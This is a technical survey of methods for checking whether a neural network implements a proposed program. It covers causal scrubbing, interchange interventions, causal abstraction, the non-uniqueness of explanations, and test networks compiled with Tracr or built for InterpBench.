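Causal scrubbing has influenced later tools more than it has served as a standard test. One of the creators of ACDC, a method that searches automatically for the connections a behaviour depends on, has said that causal scrubbing inspired it. ACDC needs only a behaviour and a way to measure it, so researchers can use ACDC to find a hypothesis and then use causal scrubbing to check it. More recent toolkits offer causal scrubbing as one test among several. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, part of the documentation for one toolkit, lists a script for it. *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability* describes an auditing tool that supports causal scrubbing, but all its numerical results come from activation patching, a simpler method that copies single activations from one run of a network into another.

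Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the network's answer unchanged. When a reader suggested adding swaps that should change the answer, the method's authors liked the idea but worried that such swaps could put the network into states that never arise on real inputs, where even a correct program might fail. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind a related approach that includes such swaps. This approach changes a variable in the program and the matching activation in the network together, then checks whether the two outputs still agree, so a program that gets every answer backwards would fail.

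## Matching the program's variables to the network's internal states

An interchange intervention makes the same change in a program and in a network. The researcher chooses two inputs, a base and a source, and one variable. They run the program on the base but give that variable the value it has on the source. They then run the network on the base and replace the matching activation with its value on the source. If the program is faithful, the two outputs should agree.

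### A swap in the running-fraction program

The running-fraction program averages `is_x` over all the tokens so far. On the base "x a x x", its last output is 3/4. The source can be any string with "x" in second place, such as "a x a a". Copying only the source's second `is_x` into the base run has this effect:

| position | token | `is_x` before | `is_x` after | output before | output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
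| 0 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | x | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

To make the same change in a network, the researcher has to specify where the network stores `is_x`. Suppose they think an MLP layer writes it to the residual stream and a later head averages it. They record the MLP layer's output at the second token of the source and insert it at the second token of the base. According to the program, this will raise the network's last output from about 3/4 to about 1.

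If the output stays at 3/4, the head must get its information elsewhere, perhaps directly from the token embeddings, even if the MLP layer's output marks every "x" perfectly. If the head's output rises to 0.9, the head seems to rely only partly on the MLP layer. The researcher should decide beforehand how close to 1 counts as agreement.

A swap can also distinguish this program from the one that divides the number of x's by the number of tokens, although the two give the same output on every string. The source "x a x x a a" has a final count of 3 and a final fraction of 1/2. The researcher copies the activation at the last position of this source into the last position of "x a x x". The output stays at 3/4 if the activation holds a count and falls to 1/2 if it holds a fraction.

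Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the program and the network agree:

```
IIA = (1/n) × Σ [ network(b; h ← h(s)) = program(b; v ← v(s)) ]
```

The sum runs over n pairs of a base b and a source s. The variable is v, the matching activation is h, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs.

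Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be high because the swap should change nothing in many of the pairs tested. In random strings of "x" and "a", base and source have the same `is_x` at a given position half the time, and in those pairs the swap should leave the output unchanged. An activation with no influence on the output would therefore score 50 per cent. To interpret an IIA, a reader needs to know how often the program predicted a change.

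### How this differs from causal scrubbing

Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the program, so it doesn't establish a correspondence between changes to the program and changes to the network. Interchange interventions include swaps that should change the output, so they can distinguish `z1 > 3` from `z1 <= 3`. A program with the comparison reversed also passes an interchange test if a later step undoes the reversal, but then it is the same program with the labels "true" and "false" swapped.

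However, an interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network running on the base input, so unlike causal scrubbing, it does not directly test whether those other parts are irrelevant. It can also create the unnatural states that worried Redwood's researchers. For example, after the swap in the table, the second position of the residual stream combines the embedding of "a" with the signal for "x".

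### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, the general theory behind these tests, treats both the program and the network as sets of variables, each with a rule for computing it from others. An intervention overrides one of these rules. The program is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the outcome into the program's terms always gives the same result as translating the change first and then making it in the program.

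The researcher has to state which activations correspond to which variable, but not what each activation means. Whatever activation occurs on an input is taken to represent the variable's value on that input. If the same activation occurs on two inputs that give the variable different values, the claimed correspondence is already false.

Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to turn a network's variables into a program's: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. They illustrate this with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

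```
y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
output = (y1 + y2 + y3) / 2
```

They drop `y3`, merge `y1` and `y2`, and then reduce the merged variable to two values, which record whether the first number is at least as large as the second:

```
first_is_larger = x1 >= x2
output = x1 if first_is_larger else x2
```

This program is right for every pair of positive numbers, but the last simplification fails an interchange test. Let the base be 2, 3 and the source 5, 1. On the source, `first_is_larger` is true, so the program outputs the base's first number, 2. In the network, the source gives `y1` = 4 and `y2` = 0, and the output becomes (4 + 0 + 5) / 2 = 4.5. The network uses the size of the difference, whereas the program keeps only its direction. This program passes the same test:

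```
gap = |x1 − x2|
output = (x1 + x2 + gap) / 2
```

Merging values is therefore safe only if the rest of the network treats the merged values alike.

In a small enough case, a researcher can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task with four shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does:

```
left   = (s1 == s2)
right  = (s3 == s4)
answer = (left == right)
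```

With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two sources. The network and the program agreed on all of them. For larger networks, researchers test only a sample of the swaps. The theory also allows measures other than IIA's average, such as the largest disagreement over all swaps, which would suit cases where a single failure matters.

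A trained network seldom represents a variable in its own separate set of neurons, so *distributed alignment search*, a method from the same research group, looks for the variable in combinations of neurons. It rotates the activation vector into new coordinates, swaps a few of them between base and source, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after a swap match the program's as often as possible. The researcher later uses this same criterion as evidence, so the final IIA has to be computed on inputs not used in training.

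### Axioms for every step

Palumbo and colleagues object that IIA compares only final outputs and never checks directly whether the network's intermediate states match the program's. Their own definition, which translates activations into program values (α) and back (γ), consists of four axioms:

| | program's value matches the network's translated state | network's answer survives insertion of the program's value |
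|---|---|---|
| one step, starting from the network's own state | component equivalence | component replaceability |
| all steps so far, starting from the input | prefix equivalence | prefix replaceability |

They tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x0 or not x1", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Their problems had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76 per cent of test cases correctly.

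Efficient methods for 2-SAT exist, but the network appeared to use brute force. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, and 34 neurons in the second MLP layer responded to particular assignments that satisfied the problem. The program has three steps:

```
clauses = parse(problem)
fired   = [rule(clauses) for rule in the 34 neuron rules]
answer  = any(fired)
```

The parsing step matched the network on every test problem when "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" counted as the same clause, but failed to match it on about 85 per cent of problems when they counted as different. Ignoring order is reasonable because it doesn't affect the answer, but these results show how much an error rate depends on which states count as equal. Replacing the first layer's output with translated clauses changed the network's answer in about 4 per cent of cases.

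Palumbo and colleagues compared two versions of the neuron rules. In the simple version, a neuron fires if any assignment on its list satisfies the problem. The detailed version uses a small decision tree, so some assignments can also suppress the neuron.

| | simple rules | decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of the 34 values is wrong | 31% | 18% |
| inserting the values changes the network's answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

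The simple rules describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the network's answers better. This is possible because the last step needs only one neuron to fire, so a mistake about one neuron makes no difference when another fires. Someone who compared only the answers would have chosen the less faithful program. Interchange interventions on single neurons could reveal some of these mistakes, but only on problems where no other neuron already determines the answer.

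The low rates of changed answers also depend on γ. Palumbo and colleagues inserted an activation of 2 to represent "fired", although α counts anything above 0.5 as firing. Without this amplification, the simple rules changed the network's answer in about 13 per cent of cases and the decision trees in about 25 per cent. The network therefore seems to use the strength of these activations, which true and false values leave out.

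### When the map can be anything

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations between activations and variables. The theory itself doesn't require this, and Geiger and colleagues argue against making the restriction part of it, since a network might store some variables in a more complicated form. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction the test becomes almost empty. If the map can be any invertible function on each layer's activations, every program that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. They assume that:

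- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so that no information about the input is lost
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to place the program's steps in order
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

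A rough example shows why the result is plausible. Suppose a network computes the running fraction by averaging, and its activations still identify the whole string. A complicated map can use a lookup table to convert the activation for "x a x x" to "count = 3". When the tester changes the count to 4, the map can supply any activation from which the network outputs 1. The counting program then passes the test even though the counting happens in the map, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce an output.

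Such maps can also be trained. Sutter and colleagues compared single neurons, rotations, and invertible neural networks that could bend the activation space. On a numerical version of the task with two pairs, rotations matched `left` and `right` well in the early layers of a small trained network but much less well in the third. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stores these variables disappeared. The most complex map reached more than 80 per cent IIA even in a network with random weights.

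The next experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The program had a single variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and so determines which name to output. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the program fitted untrained models of every size almost perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training. Rotations gave near-perfect IIA only in the fully trained model.

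On the task with two pairs, one program did not fit. It just copies its first argument and then computes the answer in one step, and it stayed near 50 per cent with all three maps. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to capture the match. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

The most common way to restrict the map is to allow only rotations. This suits variables that the network stores as directions in activation space, but it could reject a correct program if the network stores its variables differently. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA with rotations followed the network's performance more closely, but they admit that they cannot formally justify preferring rotations on that basis. Even with rotations, IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map itself had learned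 part of the task.

Researchers can also train the map on some inputs and test it on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on another, IIA on the new names was low. A map that only memorises the training names fails this test. The same maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are.

A researcher can also report how IIA rises with the complexity of the map, or repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend the second check for interpretability methods in general. If a program and a map fit the random network as well as the trained one, the match is no evidence about what training produced. Méloux and colleagues call passing this check a very low bar, and more than one program can pass it.

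### Several programs that all pass

To find out how many explanations can pass at once, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two bits is true, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be written in several ways, for example:

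```
(a or b) and not (a and b)
(a and not b) or (b and not a)
```

Méloux and colleagues chose two candidate programs for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold their variables. The programs have different intermediate variables, so they are different claims about the network. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent, and there were 159 perfect ways to match their variables to neurons.

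They also started from circuits, and found that 85 of the possible sub-networks computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of about 536 consistent readings each in terms of logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between programs and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one such match.

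These counts make the problem look worse than it would be for many realistic tasks. Méloux and colleagues count the same program in two places in the network as two incompatible explanations, so many of the explanations they count differ only in location. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, so few swaps could rule out a wrong program. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly beyond four gates. But the basic result stands, because two different programs passed every possible swap in one network.

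The problem also occurs in networks with more than a handful of neurons. In one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in the small networks, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

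An explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict a network's behaviour or help someone control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But if a researcher claims that the network runs one particular program, and a different program passes the same test, the researcher needs another test for which the two programs predict different results.

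### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour dial (10 + 3 = 1), shows how difficult it can be to settle such a disagreement. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described a transformer that seemed to place each number at an angle on a circle, add the two angles, and read off the result. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and reported that some similar networks use a different one, which they called the pizza algorithm.

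The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both give 4, and the midpoints of these two pairs lie on one line through the centre, running from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. The method fails for 5 + 11, which also gives 4, because those numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

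For numbers that wrap around at 59, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers or a multiple of it:

```
clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The extra factor in the pizza formula doesn't depend on c, so both formulas give the highest score to the same answer unless the factor is zero. But the pizza formula's scores shrink as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, which makes its answer less confident. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One pizza network solved 33 per cent of problems when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91 per cent when they left it three.

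Zhong and colleagues compared a network whose attention weights were fixed with one that had ordinary attention. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With a single circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in that network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. Small changes to either input also affected its scores in almost the same way. The two responses were 99 per cent similar, compared with 33 per cent in the ordinary network. The clock algorithm has to multiply the inputs together, which generally makes these responses different. They concluded that the fixed-attention network used the pizza algorithm and the ordinary network used the clock algorithm.

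Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the same two trained networks and reached a different conclusion. They grouped all the neurons that respond to the same circle and plotted the inputs those neurons receive. The clock algorithm should give points around the edge of a circle, while the pizza algorithm should give a filled disc. Both networks gave a filled disc, and their neurons were most active when a and b were close together.

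They also prove that the points form a disc if each neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both shifted by the same amount. If the two shifts are independent, the points form a torus, a ring-shaped surface. This happened in a network that received its two inputs side by side instead of added together. Neither case produces the clock, which they consider possible in theory but absent from networks trained in the usual ways.

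The two networks are also alike at a coarser level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximately implementing the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers spaced at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and adding the groups' scores singles out one number.

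The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured between the two networks remain, but it is now doubtful that the networks use different algorithms. The new analysis directly examines the activations at the step that was supposed to distinguish the two algorithms, so it is strong evidence against the clock as a description of that step.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the trigonometric program on the network that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and found that the program satisfied all four axioms. But this depended on how they decided whether two intermediate states were equal. The program matched the network on every test input when they counted states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, but its middle step failed on every input when they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place. A network could meet the first, looser criterion even if it had a factor like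 the pizza algorithm's, which shrinks the values but usually leaves the best answer unchanged, so the result doesn't show that the network adds angles exactly as the program does.

### How language models do arithmetic

For arithmetic in large language models, researchers have proposed accounts that look even less alike. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add with trigonometry, using geometric representations of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues argue that they use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. As pseudo-code, the heuristic account is roughly:

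```
for each arithmetic neuron:
    if the problem fits the neuron's pattern:
        raise the scores of the answers that the neuron favours
output the answer with the highest score
```

As an invented example, when a network adds 27 + 35, one neuron might make answers from 55 to 70 more likely and another might make answers ending in 2 more likely, and 62 is the only number in both groups.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for arithmetic in different formats. They gave each model the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and identified the neurons with the greatest effect on the answer in each format. The formats overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The shared neurons tended to respond to the same kinds of pattern in every format.

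The researchers then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the mistakes, including more than 97 per cent of those in addition and subtraction.

The experiment is good evidence that these neurons carry information about the answer that works across formats, but it doesn't show how the model computed the answer. The researchers copied activations at the final token from layers where the answer was already becoming readable, so they may have transferred a partly finished result. The experiment could also have succeeded if the model had found that result by trigonometry.

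The two accounts may also describe some of the same neurons. A neuron that favours answers ending in 2 repeats its response every ten numbers, as does a circle with ten positions. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to write both as programs and find a swap for which the programs predict different answers. For example, they could replace the signal for one circle and check whether the answer's last digit changes as the geometry predicts, or whether separate neurons can change independently.

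A single program may also not be enough to explain how a model does a task. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a model can process different examples of the same task by different mechanisms. Circuits found with one variant of a task could work poorly on another and share few connections with the circuits found there. The paper therefore groups examples that the model seems to process alike and looks for a circuit in each group, treating the groups as hypotheses to test. An IIA of 80 per cent could mean that a program is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for four fifths of the inputs and does not apply to the rest. Reporting the score separately for different kinds of input would help distinguish these cases.

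### Comparing networks without naming the program

If many programs fit one network, researchers can't reliably compare two networks by comparing the programs they happened to find for them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose comparing the networks that could implement each program. They treat two programs as equivalent interpretations if every network that implements one also implements the other.

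Nobody can list all the networks that share an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva's algorithm generates a sample. It alters parts of a network outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then measures how close two networks are by how well a linear function converts the activations of one into those of the other. If networks 1 and 2 share an interpretation, an altered copy of network 1 should be no closer to the original than network 2 is. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the altered copy and network 2 are equally likely to be closer to network 1, and 0 if the altered copy is always closer.

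They first tried this with known programs for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how similar the methods were.

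On the indirect-object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies likewise found one circuit in the small and medium GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. If the result is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one. However, models within a family also share a design and much of their training, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the program.

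The method doesn't require choosing one program, but it still has to restrict how a program's variables can map to a network's activations. Sun and Toneva note that if any mapping is allowed, every circuit can count as an implementation of every interpretation, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests. Sun and Toneva's algorithm compares activations only through linear functions, so it could miss a shared program that two networks store in very different forms. It also needs a circuit for each network to identify which parts can be safely altered. On the list task, Sun and Toneva could check the scores against the programs they had written, but for GPT-2 and Pythia they had only other researchers' circuits for comparison.

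## Transformers compiled from known programs

When a program passes a test on an ordinary trained network, there is no known correct program to compare it with. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a program first and then building a network that runs it. The program is then the network's ground truth, and a good method for finding or checking programs should recover it. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, builds such networks from RASP programs.

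### From RASP to weights

Tracr first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation. It then lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. It translates the operations separately into MLP blocks and attention heads, following RASP's correspondence with the transformer, and assigns these to layers so that each comes after those it depends on. Finally, it gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and writes out the weight matrices.

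A categorical variable, such as the token at a position, gets one dimension for each possible value. A numerical variable gets a single dimension, and the size of the activation there is the variable's value. For the running-fraction program with the tokens a, b, c and x, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve of them record the token, the position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the string "x a c x", after the start marker that Tracr requires, the layers do the following:

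| layer | action | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention 1 | none | – | – | – | – |
| MLP 1 | writes `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| attention 2 | writes `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | none | – | – | – | – |

The two idle layers are there only because Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

In the second attention layer, `W_QK` gives a score of 1 to every pair of positions that the selector marks as true and 0 to the rest. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100. Softmax exponentiates them, so a selected position gets e^100 (about 10^43) times the weight of an unselected one. The result is almost exactly the average that RASP specifies. The start marker gets a score of 50, so the head attends to it only if the program selects no other position. `W_OV` then writes the average of `is_x` into the `frac_prevs` dimension.

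Counting takes an extra step because an attention head can only average. To count w selected positions, it attends equally to all of them and to the start marker, reading a value of 1 from the marker and 0 from the others. The average is 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer recovers w from it. The bracket-checking network that Huang and colleagues translated had learned to use its start marker in a similar way, so at least some of Tracr's constructions resemble what training produces.

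Programmers have to rewrite some RASP programs before Tracr can compile them. For example, a selector might accept positions that meet either of two conditions. If a head added up the scores for the two conditions, a position that meets both would score 2 and a position that meets only one would score 1. After the multiplication by 100, nearly all the attention would go to the position that meets both, although the program treats the two alike. Tracr therefore doesn't accept combined selectors, and the programmer has to merge the variables into one first.

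### What a known program can test

In the compiled running-fraction network, a method that searches for circuits should find only MLP 1 and the head in attention 2. A method that checks programs should accept the three lines of RASP.

Researchers also need wrong programs to test a checker, because a checker that accepts everything would pass a test made only of correct ones. *Gradient-Based Program Repair* (2025), which is about fixing faulty programs, describes a possible source. Its RaspBugs collection contains six RASP programs and many faulty variants, made with 15 kinds of change such as replacing an operator or inverting a selector.

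Comparing outputs is enough to catch a change that alters the output. The program that counts the x's and divides by the number of tokens is harder to catch because it agrees with the compiled network on every string, even though no part of the network computes the count. A checker that accepts this program can't establish faithfulness, however many faulty programs it rejects.

Such tests evaluate the method but give no direct evidence about a program proposed for an ordinary trained network. Even if a checker makes no mistakes on compiled networks, a researcher still has to run it on a network such as GPT-2 and assume that it is equally reliable there.

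This assumption is doubtful because compiled networks are unusually easy to read. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own labelled dimensions, whereas trained networks often use the same dimensions for several purposes. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models "a minimum bar". *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) adds that Tracr relies on design choices that current language models no longer use, such as fixed position numbers and a residual stream without normalisation.

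It is less clear what a method's failure on compiled transformers would mean. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, argue that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, and so compiled models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, because a method might depend on a property that trained transformers have and compiled ones lack. Such a method could fail on compiled transformers and still work on trained ones.

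Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The running-fraction network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8, it stored the variables it needed in mostly separate dimensions and dropped the information about a, b and c. But compression changed the encoding in their sorting network, so its program was no longer an exact ground truth.

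### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted realistic weights without losing the known circuit. They train a new transformer to imitate the steps of a compiled one, building on an existing technique called interchange intervention training. Researchers normally use interchange interventions to test a finished network, but here they are part of training. When the same swap in the program and the network produces different outputs, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

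This does not constrain the parts of the network that correspond to nothing in the program. Suppose a program computes 3x + 2 in one step, and a network adds the outputs of three parts, with only the first matched to that step. The three parts could output 3x + 2, x and −x. The network is always right, and if the first part's activation is replaced with its activation on another input s, the network outputs 3s + 2, matching the program. There would be no error for training to correct, even though swapping either of the other parts on its own would change the answer.

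Strict interchange intervention training adds a term for such parts. For each pair of a base input b and a source input s, it computes three losses:

```
v = a random variable of the program
u = a random part of the network that matches no variable

interchange loss = difference between program(b; v ← v(s))
                   and network(b; part for v ← its value on s)
strictness loss  = difference between correct answer for b
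                   and network(b; u ← its value on s)
behaviour loss   = difference between correct answer for b
                   and network(b)
```

The strictness loss penalises the network if replacing the activation of a part outside the circuit with its activation on a different input affects the answer. Training therefore pushes these parts to carry no information that the output depends on, though they may still add a constant. The behaviour loss keeps the network accurate when no activations are replaced.

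The original version swaps one outside part at a time, which can miss parts that compensate for each other. For later models, Gupta and colleagues give each outside part a 50 per cent chance of being swapped, so many change together.

InterpBench contains 86 models. One performs a simplified version of the indirect-object task, with a whole layer for each step. The other 85 implement RASP programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from the TracrBench collection. Each layer of a compiled model corresponds to the same layer of the InterpBench model. The InterpBench models have up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, and the heads that belong to the circuit are chosen at random.

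The tasks include computing a running fraction, spotting spam keywords and removing repeated neighbours. Many of the later tasks only apply a function, such as doubling or cosine, to each number separately, which a single MLP layer can do.

Strictly trained weights look more natural than compiled ones. For one weight matrix in the running-fraction network, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in the compiled and strictly trained versions with that in an ordinarily trained network. On their measure, which is 0 for identical distributions, the compiled version scored 6.87 and the strictly trained version scored 0.16.

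### How firm the known circuits are

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until every swap on the validation data gave the right result. On test data, swapping single parts outside the circuit had little or no effect. The largest effect was in the running-fraction model, where swapping one such part changed the output by at least 0.05 on 9 per cent of inputs.

The same model did much worse after replacing all the parts outside the circuit at once with their average activations. Almost no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original. About 29 per cent stayed within 0.1 and 84 per cent within 0.25, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. The 14 models that choose from a fixed set of answers did better, keeping between 63 and 100 per cent accuracy.

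Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations together can put a network into unusual states, and that a numerical answer is more sensitive than a choice between categories. Both explanations are reasonable, but the "known" circuit is complete only for the kind of swap used in training. A discovery method that replaces activations with averages might include a part outside the circuit because that part matters under averaging, and InterpBench would count this as an error.

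These circuits are still much better separated from the rest of the network than those researchers find by hand. In the published indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, swapping one part of the circuit changed the answer in 2.8 per cent of cases on average, and swapping a part outside it did so in 0.9 per cent. Some parts outside the circuit had more effect than some parts inside it. In most of the InterpBench models, swapping any part of the circuit changed the answer every time.

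### How circuit-discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five ways of finding a circuit. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks how much each removal changes the output. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches parts off, and an edgewise version does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. A variant with integrated gradients averages these estimates over several intermediate points.

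Each method can return a larger or smaller circuit depending on its settings. The score therefore measures how well a method separates true connections from false ones over the whole range of settings. The comparison with ACDC came out as follows:

| method | how often ACDC's score would be higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| edge attribution with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
| edgewise subnetwork probing | 54% | 0.03 |
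| subnetwork probing | 74% | 0.0004 |
| plain edge attribution | 91% | 0.00006 |

The percentages compare a randomly chosen score from each method, with ties counting as half. ACDC and edge attribution with integrated gradients did best, with edgewise probing close behind and plain edge attribution clearly last. An earlier comparison on a few circuits, most of them found by hand, could not show whether ACDC or ordinary subnetwork probing was better, so the larger set of known circuits added information.

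The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They noticed that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. Small gradients would handicap methods that depend on them, and might not occur in an ordinary network. Lindner and colleagues warned about this kind of misleading failure.

The scores also measure only whether a method finds where the computation happens. A method could find every connection in the running-fraction circuit without determining that one part detects x's and another averages them. InterpBench's 86 small models are too few for some purposes. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which tries to train a method on some circuits and apply it to others, had to add new programs.

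### Writing more programs

RASP is hard to write, which limits the supply of test networks, so Thurnherr and Scheurer asked language models to write RASP programs. Their collection has 121 programs, each with its compiled transformer. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43.

A program counted as correct only if it passed five checks. It had to run without errors, match a Python version of the task on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator, and compile. The compiled transformer then had to give the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs. The last check matters because a correct RASP program can compile into a transformer that gives wrong outputs.

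In 2024, GPT-4-turbo solved 57 of 101 tasks in RASP, with 20 example programs in its prompt and five attempts at each task. It solved 96 per cent of the same tasks in Python, so its main difficulty was the unfamiliar language. Most of the programs it got right were short, and its score fell to 0.29 out of 1 when Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each task by its number of RASP functions. They wrote the remaining programs by hand.

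Those figures are a poor guide to current models, which can write network weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write all 20,486 weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307 points. Researchers at MIT, who first reported the ability, had obtained 517 from Astra and 25 from a network trained in the usual way. Goworek and colleagues consider that trained network a weak comparison.

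*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets six tasks in which a model has to write a working network starting from all zeros. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.86 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.83. These tasks don't involve RASP, but a model that can do them would probably find most of the TracrBench programs easy.

Goworek and colleagues suggest using networks written by language models as new test cases for interpretability, since the language model describes each network's design before writing its weights. The Breakout network is much like a compiled one. It has only 815 nonzero weights, and its units act as on/off switches that predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there.

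This works less well when there is no simple program to translate. Astra's networks recognised handwritten digits correctly only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a trained network of the same design. Test cases of this kind would be more varied than Tracr's, but would therefore have the same bias towards tasks with short programs.

### Reading the program back

Compiled networks also provide training data for a decompiler, which takes in weights and outputs a program. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer on the resulting pairs of weights and programs. The transformer receives each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece.

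They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one, the decompiler saw the correct beginning of the program before predicting each next piece. In the other, it had only its own earlier output to continue from:

| | given the correct beginning | working alone |
|---|---|---|
| identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| runs without errors | 60% | 91% |
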